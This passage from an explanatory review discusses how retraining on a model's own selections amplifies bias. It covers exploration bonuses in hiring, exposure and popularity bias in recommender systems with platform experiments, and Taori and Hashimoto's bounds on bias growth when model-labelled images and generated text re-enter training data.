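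Li and colleagues give the example of a model that selects 50 theatre graduates for interview when recruiters had interviewed only five. In real use the model would learn from all 50, but in the replay it learns from only five, so it remains uncertain about theatre graduates and keeps giving them a large bonus. The replay may therefore overstate how long the exploring model would keep favouring unusual applicants, which would make the 24.3% figure too high. If the five were better than the other 45 in ways the data don't record, the model would also rate theatre graduates too highly.

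Neither model showed any sign of learning during the 16 months. The Black and Hispanic share of the exploring model's choices did not fall, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that these applicants did well enough for the model not to lower their scores. That is plausible, but the share would also have stayed high if the model had received too few outcomes to change its predictions. The study is therefore good evidence about which applicants the bonus selects, but much weaker evidence that retraining on those selections corrects a mistaken prediction.

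To examine learning directly, Li and colleagues ran a simulation in which every applicant had an outcome, whether or not the firm had interviewed them. They steadily raised the quality of Black applicants over 2018 until, by the end of the year, the firm would have hired every one of them. The exploring model learned this quickly. It chose more Black applicants at first because of the bonus, and later because its predictions for them had risen. The ordinary model eventually learned it too, but much more slowly, because it selected so few Black applicants for interviews. When the researchers improved white or Asian applicants instead, the ordinary model learned quickly because it was already selecting plenty of them.

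When a simulation lowered the quality of Black or Hispanic applicants, the exploring model chose fewer of them. An employer who adopts the exploration bonus to increase diversity would therefore keep the increase only if the new recruits do well by the firm's own standards.

### Hiding race and gender

Both models used applicants' race, ethnicity and gender as inputs, which many employers do not record or would avoid using for legal reasons. When Li and colleagues removed this information from the exploring model, the Black and Hispanic share of its choices fell from 24% to 14%. This was still above the recruiters' 9.4% and almost equal to these groups' share of applications. The estimated hiring rate fell slightly.

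The shares of other groups among those interviewed changed more, with the Asian share rising from 43% to 63% and the white share falling from 33% to 23%. When the model had data on race, being Asian counted as a common characteristic and reduced an applicant's bonus. Without that data, many Asian applicants looked unusual because of their less common education and work histories. The blinded model also gave them more credit for attending a highly ranked university.

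### Reserving interviews for each group

Li and colleagues also tried the ordinary model with a quota that made its choices match the mix of applicants. The estimated hiring rate dropped to about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. They attribute the drop to the timing of the quota's selections. The firm interviewed about six people from each round of 100 applications, so in practice the quota reserved one place per round for a Black or Hispanic applicant, whether several looked strong or none did. The exploring model chose more Black and Hispanic applicants overall, but it could take three in one round and none in the next.

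This explanation seems incomplete. Compared with the ordinary model without a quota, the quota moved only about 17% of interviews away from white applicants. Even if none of those interviews had led to a hire, the hiring rate would still have been around 27% as long as the other interviews led to hires as often as before. Either the model's other choices also became worse, the moved interviews were unusually valuable, or the weighted estimate is unreliable. The result still shows that a quota over very small batches can work badly. A university that admits a whole class at once would not have this problem, and an employer could reduce it by applying the quota over several months.

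### Does the bonus have to favour minorities?

The scoring rule doesn't mention minorities. Eastwood's *Exploration-based algorithms can improve hiring quality and diversity* quotes Li as saying that the algorithm isn't looking for Black and Hispanic candidates, who benefit because they "are more rare". The bonus depends on every recorded characteristic, so a white applicant with an unusual career can also earn a large one. On average, Black and Hispanic applicants received only slightly larger bonuses than others, but that may have been enough to change the outcome. When a model selects only the top 6%, a small addition to the score can move many applicants above the cutoff.

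Adding the bonus can also reduce a minority group's share. Women were a minority of applicants, and their share fell from 41% of the ordinary model's choices to 38% of the exploring model's. They made up 34% of the recruiters' choices. At a company that had mostly hired Black graduates of local colleges, the same formula could well favour white applicants from elsewhere.

There is a theoretical reason to expect minorities to benefit in general. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models a series of firms that each hire the candidate who looks best, using shared records of past hires. The groups are equally skilled, but firms have to learn separately how to interpret each group's CVs and references. A few bad early hires can then permanently deter firms from hiring minority candidates, as six defaults deterred the lender with 20 loans.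 The error tends to correct itself when the groups are the same size, but it often persists when they aren't, and the expected loss from passing over better candidates then grows in proportion to the number of hires.

Komiyama and Noda propose a subsidy for hiring people firms know little about, calculated like the exploration bonus. With the subsidy, the loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires, so a hundred times as many hires would mean about ten times the loss. They show that the subsidy can end once firms have enough data, because the natural variety among candidates then keeps firms learning. The bonus favours the minority here only because the model assumes that the groups are equally skilled and that firms know less about the smaller one.

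They are less positive about the Rooney Rule, a policy from American football that requires employers to interview at least one minority finalist. The rule gives firms a chance to correct a low opinion of minority candidates, but it can also take a place from a stronger majority candidate. Their analysis supports using it temporarily.

### From replay to real hiring

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal test would randomly assign applications to recruiters, an ordinary model or one that explores. Recommendation platforms have tried exploration on live users, but no employer appears to have published such a trial. Researchers have mostly used experiments with AI in hiring to study questions other than whom to interview, such as how to conduct the interviews. In one experiment described by Chicago Booth, applicants interviewed by an AI voice agent were 12% more likely to receive a job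 offer than those interviewed by a person.

Bandit methods for hiring predate Li and colleagues' paper. *Making the Cut* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2019) used one to decide which applicants should get a further, more expensive round of assessment, and tested it in simulations on graduate admissions data. That method was designed to choose the best group from the current applicants, whereas Li and colleagues' bonus is also meant to improve decisions about future ones.

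The closest thing to exploration on a working platform is a prototype by IBM, the recruitment software company Workable and Lancaster University. In *Humble AI in the real-world*, Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025) repeatedly hid random parts of each candidate's profile and recorded how much the candidate's rank moved. Recruiters can switch on a second list of the candidates whose rank is least certain and choose how many to see. In 15 of 16 example job adverts, the usual shortlist and the one that allowed for uncertainty shared less than a third of their combined names.

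The candidates on this list are not necessarily the ones an employer would learn most from, because a rank that changes when part of a profile is missing does not show that the training data lacks similar people. Nair and colleagues discussed the prototype with 30 recruiters, human resources staff and policymakers, but did not measure hiring decisions. One participant warned that recruiters might blame the candidate for the model's uncertainty. If they did, they would pass over the people on the second list, and the next model would have no more training data about them than the last.

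Exploration by one employer may matter more if the others all use the same software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4 million applications screened by a single vendor's algorithms. About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants were for positions where the screening had an adverse impact on their group under US employment discrimination standards. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than would be expected by chance. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer can normally prove themselves at another, which leaves a record of their ability. If every employer rejects them, no such record exists, so a vendor that retrained on its clients' hiring outcomes would have no evidence that it had been wrong about them.

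## Recommendations trained on clicks they produced

A video app can try out an unfamiliar video more easily than an employer can interview an unfamiliar applicant, because a poor recommendation wastes only a few seconds of a viewer's time. That may be why platforms have run live randomised tests of exploration, while such tests are missing from lending and hiring.

A recommender system predicts how likely each user is to click on, watch or like each item, and shows the items with the highest predictions. The platform logs what users do and retrains the system on that log. Users can click only on what the system shows them, so each training set reflects what the previous model recommended. In Pagan and colleagues' classification, this is mainly an ML model loop, although bad recommendations can also drive users away.

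In this section, bias means a mismatch between how much attention items get and how much users would like them, or a difference in how well the system serves different groups of users or creators. Most live tests instead measure how many different items get an audience.

### Position, exposure and popularity

Suppose two videos are equally good, and each gets a click from 20% of the users who notice it. The app puts video A at the top of the screen, where 80% of users notice it, and video B further down, where 20% do. Of 1,000 users, 160 click on A and 40 click on B. A model that treats clicks as a measure of quality will rate A four times as highly as B and keep it at the top.

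This is *position bias*, which De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) define in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* as the tendency of items in higher places to get more attention whatever their quality. It leads to *popularity bias*, in which popular items appear more often, collect more clicks and so look even more relevant. If the app moves B down because it got few clicks, and only 10% of users notice it there, B gets 20 clicks in the next round and the gap grows.

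A third video, C, is never shown to anyone, so it gets no clicks. A video that everybody disliked would get none either, so a lack of clicks could mean that users dislike a video or that they never saw it. De Pasquale and colleagues call this ambiguity *exposure bias*. New videos and new creators all start in C's position, and new creators have no earlier successes for the model to learn from.

Better predictions would not remove the problem entirely. If the model correctly predicts that 20.1% of users would like A and 20.0% would like B, it will still put A first every time, and A will get four times the attention.

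### Early simulations

Few academics can experiment on a real platform, so much of the early evidence came from simulations. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, ten new items arrived and every user consumed one item, based on how much they expected to like it and how high it ranked in their recommendation list.

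Chaney and colleagues simulated four common types of recommender and compared them with one that recommended items at random and one that was given every user's true tastes. In one version of the simulation, the recommender trained once, after 50 steps, and then ran for another 50. In the other, it started after ten steps and retrained at each of the remaining 90. They averaged the results over ten simulated worlds.

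The study measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number that either had. If one user has consumed items 1 to 10 and another items 6 to 15, their similarity is 5/15, or a third. Some similarity is desirable, because people with similar tastes should end up with similar items. After a single round of training, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the excess soon faded. With repeated training, the excess kept growing without users enjoying the items any more. The users who got the least enjoyment relative to the ideal were generally those whose behaviour had converged most with a similar user's.

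In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated how repeated retraining affects a minority group, in this case women. They started with about a million real film ratings from 4,331 men and 1,709 women, with the women contributing a quarter of the ratings. In each of 20 rounds, a recommender trained on the ratings and gave every user a list of films. The simulation then picked a film from each list, favouring those near the top, and added an estimated rating for it to the user's record.

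The recommended films became more popular on average from round to round with all three algorithms tested. If the data hold D ratings, and a round adds K more for films whose average popularity is higher by θ, the average popularity in the data rises by:

Kθ / (D + K)

If each of the 6,040 users adds one rating to the original million, this comes to about 0.6% of θ per round. The derivation assumes that recommended films are always more popular than the films already in the data, so it explains how the bias builds up but not what causes it.

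Women's records also changed more than men's. Their mix of genres moved towards that of the whole population, which men's ratings dominated. Mansoury and colleagues point out that the data about women's tastes changed, not the tastes themselves. The simulation probably overstates the drift, because its users chose films by their position in the list, regardless of genre.

### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

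Inverse-probability weighting can correct for position if the platform knows how likely each user was to notice each item. In the example of the two videos, 160 clicks divided by 0.8 and 40 clicks divided by 0.2 both equal 200, so the model would rate A and B equally. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make their simulated users both less alike and better off.

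When the platform shows an item, it has to log the item, its position and the probability of showing it, because these are difficult to work out after the model has changed. As with loans and audits, weighting cannot help with items that had no chance of selection, such as video C.

Very small probabilities also cause problems. Suppose 10% of the users who see a video would click on it, and the platform estimates this rate from 10,000 visits.

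| Chance of showing the video | Expected showings | Expected clicks | Weight of each click | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 500 | 2 | 0.4 points |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 100 | 3.2 points |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 10 points |

In the last row, the estimate is 0% if nobody happens to click, 10% if one person does and 20% if two do. In training, one accidental click on this video would count as much as 500 clicks on the video in the first row. A platform can cap the weights to prevent this, but rarely shown items then count for too little again.

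In *PinEqualizer*, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest handles new content. They conclude that simple reweighting is not enough when a model severely underrates new items, because the model shows them so rarely that they generate little data.

### Reserving some exposure for unfamiliar items

The other remedy is exploration, which collects the missing data. The simplest version reserves some places for new or little-known items. The short-video app Kwai, for example, sets aside 2% of exposures for a system that finds 200 suitable viewers for each new video, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Creator-Side Recommender System*, explain. Pinterest adds a bonus for uncertainty, like the one for unusual job applicants, and shrinks it as an item accumulates showings:

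bonus = α / √(1 + β × number of showings)

*Thompson sampling* achieves something similar with random draws. The system draws each item's score at random from the range of plausible values, then ranks the items by these scores. Suppose it predicts that 40% of viewers will finish a familiar video, with a standard error of 1 point, and that 35% will finish a new one, with a standard error of 10 points. If the errors follow bell curves, the new video will rank above the familiar one about three times in ten. As the system collects more data on the new video, the range narrows and the video ranks first less often, unless it proves to be better.

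Exploration requires a platform to accept short-term losses. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* that in ordinary tests, exploration often has no effect on engagement or reduces it, because its benefits take much longer to appear.

Exploration may also be only part of the answer. Gudmundsson and colleagues tallied the gains from individual changes made since 2024 to Pinterest's pages of related images. Giving the system a separate pool of new content to draw on increased engagement with little-known items by 16.9%. Improving the ranking model's inputs increased it by 18.5%. This included randomly hiding items' past engagement during training so that the model learned to judge items by their content. A simple exploration bonus added 3.1%, and a more sophisticated one added a further 5.3%.

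### Dividing users, videos and data

A standard randomised test on a platform divides users into two groups and gives only one of them the new system. This works badly for measuring exploration, because both groups' recommendations draw on the same records. If a new video gets its first 100 likes from the exploring group, it starts to appear for the other group as well. The test could then show that both groups discovered the same number of videos, even if exploration was responsible for all the discoveries.

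Su and colleagues, most of them at Google, therefore divided both the users and the videos of a short-video platform with billions of users into groups. Users see only the videos in their own group, and all of a creator's videos go into the same group. Each group needs the same share of users as of videos, such as 5% of each, because if 5% of users explored the entire collection, they would spread their attention too thinly to make much difference to any video.

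This shows whether exploration helps videos find an audience. To measure how exploration affects the next model, Su and colleagues ran a separate test that divided the training data. One group of users received ordinary recommendations and another received recommendations chosen by Thompson sampling. The researchers trained a separate model on each group's data, then used both models without exploration, so that any difference in performance had to come from the data.

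### What the Google experiments found

In the first experiment, the exploring group had places reserved for new and little-known videos. Su and colleagues counted how many videos received a given number of positive interactions, such as likes. They started counting a video's interactions only after it had collected enough to lose access to the reserved places, so those places did not directly inflate the count.

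| Positive interactions after exploration ended | Period | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

Exploration therefore produced more big hits and more modest successes, which suggests that the ordinary system had been failing to recommend good videos. The gap between the groups widened over time because creators in the exploring group made more videos that attracted viewers.

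A system that used Thompson sampling to rank videos had a much smaller effect, raising the number of videos that passed the two seven-day thresholds by 5.3% and 5.7%. It could only reorder videos that an earlier stage had shortlisted, and it applied exploration to just one of its predictions, whether a user would finish the video.

The evidence on user satisfaction comes from three other tests. Su and colleagues used a model based on survey answers to predict how many people had a satisfying experience each day.

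In one test, Su and colleagues hid a random share of all videos from each user for four weeks. The number of satisfied users fell, and the drop grew over time. It also grew roughly linearly with the share of videos hidden. Su and colleagues infer that making more videos discoverable would make users more satisfied. This inference is plausible but indirect, since losing videos at random is not the exact opposite of discovering new ones, and they acknowledge that the benefit may level off.

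In a six-week test of the Thompson sampling system, the number of satisfied users rose. Users also interacted positively with 1.25% more topics.

The test with divided training data is the most relevant to retraining. The model trained on the exploring group's data was less uncertain about its predictions and satisfied more users, and its advantage grew over three months. This is direct evidence that exploration can improve the next version of a model, which neither the lending simulations nor the replay of past job applications could provide. But the test measured satisfaction across all users, so it does not show whether exploration helped the people the old model served worst.

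Small changes to recommendations can have large and mixed effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment on a video platform that changed at most one in 400 recommendations. During the week of the campaign, total use rose by about 2% and use at night by nearly 15%. Some of the effect on engagement lasted for weeks. More viewing at night may not be good for viewers, so a platform that judges exploration by engagement alone could count a harmful change as an improvement.

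### The cost of dividing a platform

Dividing the videos gives each user fewer to choose from, which can itself affect the results. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured this effect at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, by comparing groups that all used the same recommender. One group of viewers could see new content from 70% of creators, and another of the same size from only 10%. The second group spent 12.3% less time on new content and finished 19.0% fewer of the items. In a smaller group, with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, the losses were 29.8% and 41.8%. Google's groups of 5% fall between these two sizes.

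Shen and colleagues explain the loss by noting that the best of a few items usually suits a viewer less well than the best of many. If a few items suit a viewer far better than all the rest, keeping a share *p* of the items reduces engagement by about:

1 − p^(1/α)

α is lower when exceptionally good matches are more common. The formula doesn't include the size of the platform, so having more videos would not help. With α set at 9.2 to fit the fall in completed items, the formula predicts that hiding a random 10% of all content would reduce completions by 1.1%. In a separate test, they fell by 0.9%, give or take 0.7 points. But the formula predicted too small a loss for the 2% group.

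Both groups in a test of exploration suffer this loss, so most of it cancels out when researchers compare them. But the researchers are measuring exploration on a platform with a poorer choice of videos than the real one. New finds might be worth more there than on the full platform, or good ones might be scarcer.

Gudmundsson and colleagues rejected this design for Pinterest. They thought that dividing every type of content across three parts of the site would take too many resources, give inaccurate results for users, and limit how many tests could run at once. Instead, they show one group of users only content from before the test began. Other users see new content but lose an equal amount at random, so that both groups have the same number of items to choose from.

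By this measure, the benefit of new content to successful visits was 24% larger in 2025 than in 2024 in North America, and 49% larger elsewhere. These figures don't show how much of the increase came from exploration, because the new content itself may also have improved.

### Wider coverage and fairness between groups

Discovering more items does not necessarily distribute attention more fairly. Suppose 100 new videos find an audience each week, and 10 of them come from a minority group whose members make 20% of all videos. If exploration raises the total to 150, Google's measure would show a 50% improvement. But if the minority's number rises only to 12, its share falls from 10% to 8%, even though both groups gain.

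Group fairness usually means comparable treatment, according to *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026). For example, different groups of users might get equally good recommendations, or relevant items from different groups might get similar exposure. Live tests of exploration published in 2025 and 2026 do not appear to have measured either for demographic groups. They do report other benefits for creators:

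- On Kwai, Chen and colleagues divided both users and creators. The first version of their system increased the number of new videos that reached 10,000 exposures by 8.4%, compared with a system that already favoured new videos. After 21 days with the final version, 2.9% more creators were posting each day. Chen and colleagues do not say which creators these were.
- In another test that divided both users and items, *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025) reports a 10% increase in the number of items available to recommend. The system achieved this with fewer exploratory showings, and users were more satisfied with what they saw.
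- On Pinterest, the number of creators and other providers whose content passed a set share of engagement rose by 99% between 2024 and 2025. This compares two years and not two randomised groups, so other changes to the site may have contributed.

*User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) describes an earlier live test that measured popular creators separately from the rest. The system increased exposure for new content by 0.76%. The number of creators active each day rose by 0.17% among those with more than 1,000 followers, but by only 0.06% among the others. These differences are small and the test lasted three weeks, so they are weak evidence of a widening gap, but they show that a platform can give new content more exposure while its established creators gain the most.

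Measures of novelty can be misleading in a similar way. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) reports that more varied recommendations increased engagement with creators whom a user had not watched before, but those creators may already have been popular with other users.

There is even less evidence about groups of users. Su and colleagues found that their system's uncertainty was higher for new and unpopular videos, but about the same for frequent and infrequent users (a correlation of 0.02). Exploration based on this uncertainty would therefore favour those videos without doing much extra to learn about users with sparse records. These users may need exploration most, since poor recommendations can make their records even sparser.

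A simulation suggests that exploration alone may do little for fairness between individual creators. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues, 2025) models a new platform where all users agree on which creators are best. Users see one creator at a time and follow only those they prefer to everyone they already follow. The outcome is fair to the third-best creator, for example, if they end up among the three most followed. When the platform recommended creators by popularity, each creator got a fair outcome in at least 57% of runs. When it recommended them entirely at random, that minimum was 58%.

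Random recommendations give creators equal exposure on average, but a good creator gains nothing from users who have just seen a better one. Jaoua and colleagues propose showing every ordered pair of creators to equal numbers of users in the first two rounds. With three creators there are six such pairs. If a different user sees each pair, the best creator gets four followers, the second-best three and the third two, so their follower counts rank them correctly. The platform can then switch to any other recommender.

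With this start, every creator got a fair outcome in at least 80% of runs. But the benefit shrank when the platform already had a strong bias towards some creators. The method would also be hard to use at scale, because 1,000 creators would require almost a million groups of users.

A platform that wants fairness between groups can also require it directly. De Pasquale and colleagues describe ranking rules that guarantee each group a minimum exposure, adjusted for position. If the three places in a list have visibilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, a creator in last place gets 14% of the exposure rather than a third. The system then searches for the rankings that meet the minimum with the least loss of relevance. Such a rule requires the platform to know which group each creator belongs to, and it may have to stay in place permanently, since even an accurate model can concentrate attention on a few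 creators.

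## Image labels and text that return as training data

In photo tagging, people often choose what to photograph and a model supplies the label, whereas a recommendation platform chooses what people see and people supply the clicks. Taori and Hashimoto tested what happens when such photos, or text, become training data for the next model. Every photo has a label, unlike the refused loans, but some of the labels are an earlier model's guesses.

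Bias here means the difference between how often something occurs in a model's output and how often it occurs in the human-labelled data, for example the label "female" or a toxic sentence. The human data is the standard, so this measure leaves out any prejudice already in the human labels.

### Nurses and doctors

Always choosing the likelier label can quickly amplify a bias. Suppose a dataset has 90 indistinguishable photos of female nurses and doctors, 60 labeled "nurse" and 30 labeled "doctor", and a model labels 90 more. If the model labels them all "nurse", the share of photos with that label rises from 67% to 83%, and another 90 photos raise it to 89%. If the model samples the labels instead, the share stays at about 67%.

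Sampling costs accuracy. If 60 of the 90 new women really are nurses, the two methods do as follows on average.

| Method | Nurses labelled correctly | Doctors labelled correctly | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likelier label | 60 of 60 | 0 of 30 | 60 of 90 |
| Sampling | 40 of 60 | 10 of 30 | 50 of 90 |

Sampling gets the proportions right, but it still mislabels most of the doctors and now mislabels a third of the nurses too. As with the loan applicants, it also can't correct a bias in the original human labels.

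### A condition on the training method

Taori and Hashimoto call a training method *uniformly faithful* if its models' outputs have nearly the same bias as the training data. Their 2022 preprint called this "consistent calibration". Calibration more often refers to whether events that a model assigns a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, which may be why they changed the name.

To define it exactly, let φ(x, y) be a number that depends on an input x and its label y, such as 1 if the label is "nurse" and 0 otherwise. If f(x) is the label that the trained model gives, the method has an error of at most δ when

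|average of φ(x, y) in the training data − average of φ(x, f(x)) in the model's output| ≤ δ

This must hold on average over repeated training runs, and for every possible labelling of the same inputs, because the training labels change from one generation to the next. In the nurse example, sampling has an error of zero. Always giving the more likely label has an error of one third, which would rise to almost one half if the data were split nearly evenly.

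### Why the bias stops growing

With *m* new human-labelled and *k* new model-labelled examples in each round, Taori and Hashimoto's limit on the total bias is

(m + k)/m × δ

With an error of 0.02, the limit is 0.04 if people label half of the new examples (m = k) and 0.10 if they label a fifth (k = 4m).

The limit stays finite over endless rounds because the human labels dilute the model's errors. Suppose the training data have drifted from the original human data by an amount *b*. The model adds at most δ, so its labels are off by at most b + δ, while the new human labels are not off at all. The average drift in the new batch is then at most:

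k(b + δ) / (m + k)

When *b* reaches kδ/m, this expression equals *b*. The new batch is then no more biased than the existing data, so adding it causes no further drift. With k = 4m and an error of 0.02, the data can drift by at most 0.08, and the model trained on them adds a final 0.02. If people stopped labelling, *m* would be zero and the drift would have no limit.

The developer also keeps all the old data, which slows the drift. Taori and Hashimoto give a more exact formula that accounts for the size of the dataset. For a dataset that grows from 50,000 to 500,000 examples over 90 rounds, the maximum bias under this formula is 0.034 with half human labels and 0.049 with one-fifth human labels. In the second case, the dataset would have to grow more than 30,000-fold before the maximum passed 0.09. If the developer discarded old data, the bias could reach that level much sooner.

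The proof assumes that δ does not grow as the dataset does. It also limits only the average over many runs, so a single run can exceed the limit. Taori and Hashimoto estimate δ from the first model they train. This estimate may be too low because δ is defined over every possible labelling, not only the first.

### Dogs and cooks

Taori and Hashimoto's first experiment used small pictures in ten categories, and half of the pictures showed dogs. They started with 50,000 pictures and added 5,000 in each of 90 rounds. The share of pictures that the model labelled "dog" rose by 0.8% when the model supplied four fifths of the new labels, and by 0.3% when it supplied half. Both increases were well below the limit.

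Accuracy also improved, by 1.6% and 2.4% respectively, because each model had more data than the last. A developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the rise in bias. But bias does not always rise with accuracy. When the researchers cut training short, the models were both less accurate and more biased, and with half human labels their bias fell over time.

To test whether the limit was too cautious, the researchers trained each model on a random 50,000 of the available pictures, so that extra data could not make it more faithful. The bias then grew more and came closer to the limit. Running so many rounds takes a huge number of pictures, so the experiment used computer-generated ones, and the "human" labels were actually produced by a highly accurate classifier. A shorter test on real pictures gave similar results.

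The second experiment was about gender. The imSitu dataset contains photos labelled with the activity shown and the people and objects involved. People labelled 67% of the cooking photos as showing a woman, but earlier research had found that a model trained on the dataset labelled 84% that way. Taori and Hashimoto looked at all the activities where between 60% and 80% of the human labels were female.

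| Source of labels | Share female |
|---|---|
| People | 70% |
| First model | 90% |
| After 16 rounds, half of new labels from the model | 95% |
| After 16 rounds, four fifths of new labels from the model | 97% |

Most of the bias came from the first training, before the feedback loop began. The limit did not constrain the bias, because an error of 20 points with half human labels allows a female share of up to 110%. Fresh human data also helped little, and the bias still reached 95% when people supplied half of the new labels. With a training method this unfaithful, changing the method would help a developer more than collecting more labels.

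Activities with mostly male labels moved the other way. In those where people had labelled 31% of the photos female, the share the models labelled female fell below 10%. The overall balance of male and female labels in the dataset could therefore look stable while the labels for each activity became more stereotyped.

### Generated text and deliberate overfitting

For the third experiment, Taori and Hashimoto split sentences from the web into an opening and a continuation, and trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to write the continuation. They started with 20,000 sentences and added 5,000 in each of 13 rounds. The model wrote four fifths of the new continuations. They measured how many outputs a separate classifier labeled toxic, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetition, because the model's more repetitive outputs often contained many of them.

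A language model gives a probability for each possible next word, and different methods turn these probabilities into text. *Nucleus sampling* draws each word at random from the most likely candidates, in this case those that together had 90% of the probability. *Beam search* keeps several partial continuations at once, here ten, and looks for the most likely one overall, much as the model that calls every woman a nurse picks the most likely label.

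Taori and Hashimoto's remedy relies on a conjecture called *distributional generalisation*. Many image classifiers always give the label they rate most likely, yet their labels occur in roughly the same proportions as in the training data. The conjecture is that the proportions match when a model has fitted its training examples perfectly. One way to picture this is that the model has memorised which individual women are nurses and which are doctors, and labels each new photo like the memorised one it most resembles. About a third of the time, that memorised photo will show a doctor. The conjecture covers only biases measured over groups that the model can reliably tell apart.

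Developers usually stop training language models long before the models fit their data perfectly. Taori and Hashimoto therefore overfitted GPT-2 on purpose, with five times as much training and a higher learning rate, and then used beam search as before. In the table, coherence measures how closely a continuation matches its opening, and copying is the share of five-token sequences (a token is a word or part of one) that also occur in the training data. Both measures describe the first model only.

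| Method | Quotation marks per output, first and last model | Toxic outputs, first and last model | Coherence | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.1 | 23% | – | – |
| Beam search | 2.5 → 5.7 | 14.5% → 11.5% | 0.35 | 11% |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.4 → 0.6 | 14.5% → 14.5% | 0.29 | 2% |
| Beam search, overfitted | 0.6 → 0.8 | about 19% → 17% | 0.26 | 25% |

With ordinary beam search, the number of quotation marks more than doubled and exceeded the theoretical limit, which is a little under 5 for 13 rounds. This doesn't contradict the proof, because beam search isn't guaranteed to be faithful, and the first model's error was evidently a poor guide to later models' errors. Toxicity fell, which most developers would welcome, but by this definition the bias still grew because toxicity moved further from its level in the human text.

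Overfitting nearly eliminated the growth in repetition but made the model much worse at predicting new text. Taori and Hashimoto's preprint reports that perplexity on new text rose from 32 to 599. The overfitted model was also less coherent and copied more than twice as much of its training data, which is a privacy risk if the data contain personal details.

Nucleus sampling was about as stable as overfitting, produced more coherent text and copied far less. The overfitted model's only clear advantage was a toxicity rate closer to that of human text. On this evidence, a developer who can sample has little reason to overfit. In a later experiment on language models, overfitting also failed to stop political bias from growing.

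Taori and Hashimoto compared overfitting with a simpler method from healthcare, which discards the new examples the model is least confident about. Discarding 5% or 10% made little difference to repetition. Discarding 20% or 50% reduced repetition about as much as overfitting did, but toxicity still ended 12 points below the human level, compared with 6 points for overfitting.

### Inputs that change

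The proof assumes that the inputs stay the same and only the labels change. This is reasonable for photo tags, because a tagging model probably has little influence on what people photograph. But Taori and Hashimoto acknowledge that inputs can change for other reasons, such as when the iPhone changed the pictures people took and posted. They also assume that the model supplies a constant share of new data, that people post its outputs without picking the ones they like, and that only one model is involved.

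The assumption about inputs is harder to defend for web text. In the GPT-2 experiment, people wrote every opening and the model only continued them. On the web, a model can write a whole page and influence its subject, so there may be no human input that stays constant.

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) compared web pages that a detector classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted with other pages from the same period. The AI pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning, and their average positive sentiment score was about twice as high (0.70 against 0.34). In months with more AI text, pages across the whole sample were also more similar in meaning and more positive. The researchers found no significant evidence that AI text made the web less accurate or its style more uniform.

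Some of this difference may come from the kinds of page that people use AI to write. A shop's product page is likely to be cheerful whoever writes it. Whatever the cause, the next model's training data will contain more cheerful pages on similar subjects. The theorem does not cover that kind of change.

The web also contains text from many models. Dolezal and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether model collapse happens only when a model trains on its own output or also when many models train on one another's.

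### How much of the web models write

The limit on bias depends only on the model's share of new data. If that share is *s*, then (m + k)/m equals 1/(1 − s).

| Model's share of new data | Multiplier | Limit when δ is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.022 |
| 35% | 1.5 | 0.031 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.040 |
| 80% | 5 | 0.100 |

Dolezal and colleagues estimate that about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, compared with almost none before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) also estimate about 35% for pages published since that release. The Pew Research Center, which published their study, cautions that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and that those pages are not a random sample.

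Estimates for all pages, old and new, vary more. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages in July 2026. For August, Visokay, Pan and colleagues estimated about 24% across all languages and 33% for English pages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). Both teams took their pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training data, and used the detector Open Pangram.

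Visokay and colleagues correct for AI text that the detector misses, but this correction explains only a small part of the gap. If the detector catches 72% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text, a flagged share of 10% implies a true share of about 13%. The rest of the gap probably comes from different thresholds and from Visokay and colleagues' exclusion of very short pages. The true level is uncertain but clearly rising. They estimate that the share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. At the later rate, half of all pages would contain AI text by late 2029.

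With a share of 35%, the multiplier is still only 1.5, so a faithful training method would keep the added bias small. But a training set can contain a larger share of AI-written text than the web does. *Recycling the Web* (2025) reports that models trained on equal amounts of synthetic and web text performed better overall. If a quarter of the web text were AI-written, people would have written only 37.5% of the mixture, and the multiplier would be 2.7. As the experiment with dogs demonstrated, better performance does not show that bias stayed the same.

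### Telling human text from model text

Developers can only increase the share of human data if they can recognise it. Visokay and colleagues report that the detector used in these studies caught 72% of AI-generated English texts in one benchmark, but only 36% of those in other languages. To measure false alarms, they ran it on pages from before 2022, when there was very little AI text on the web. It flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that combine English with another language.

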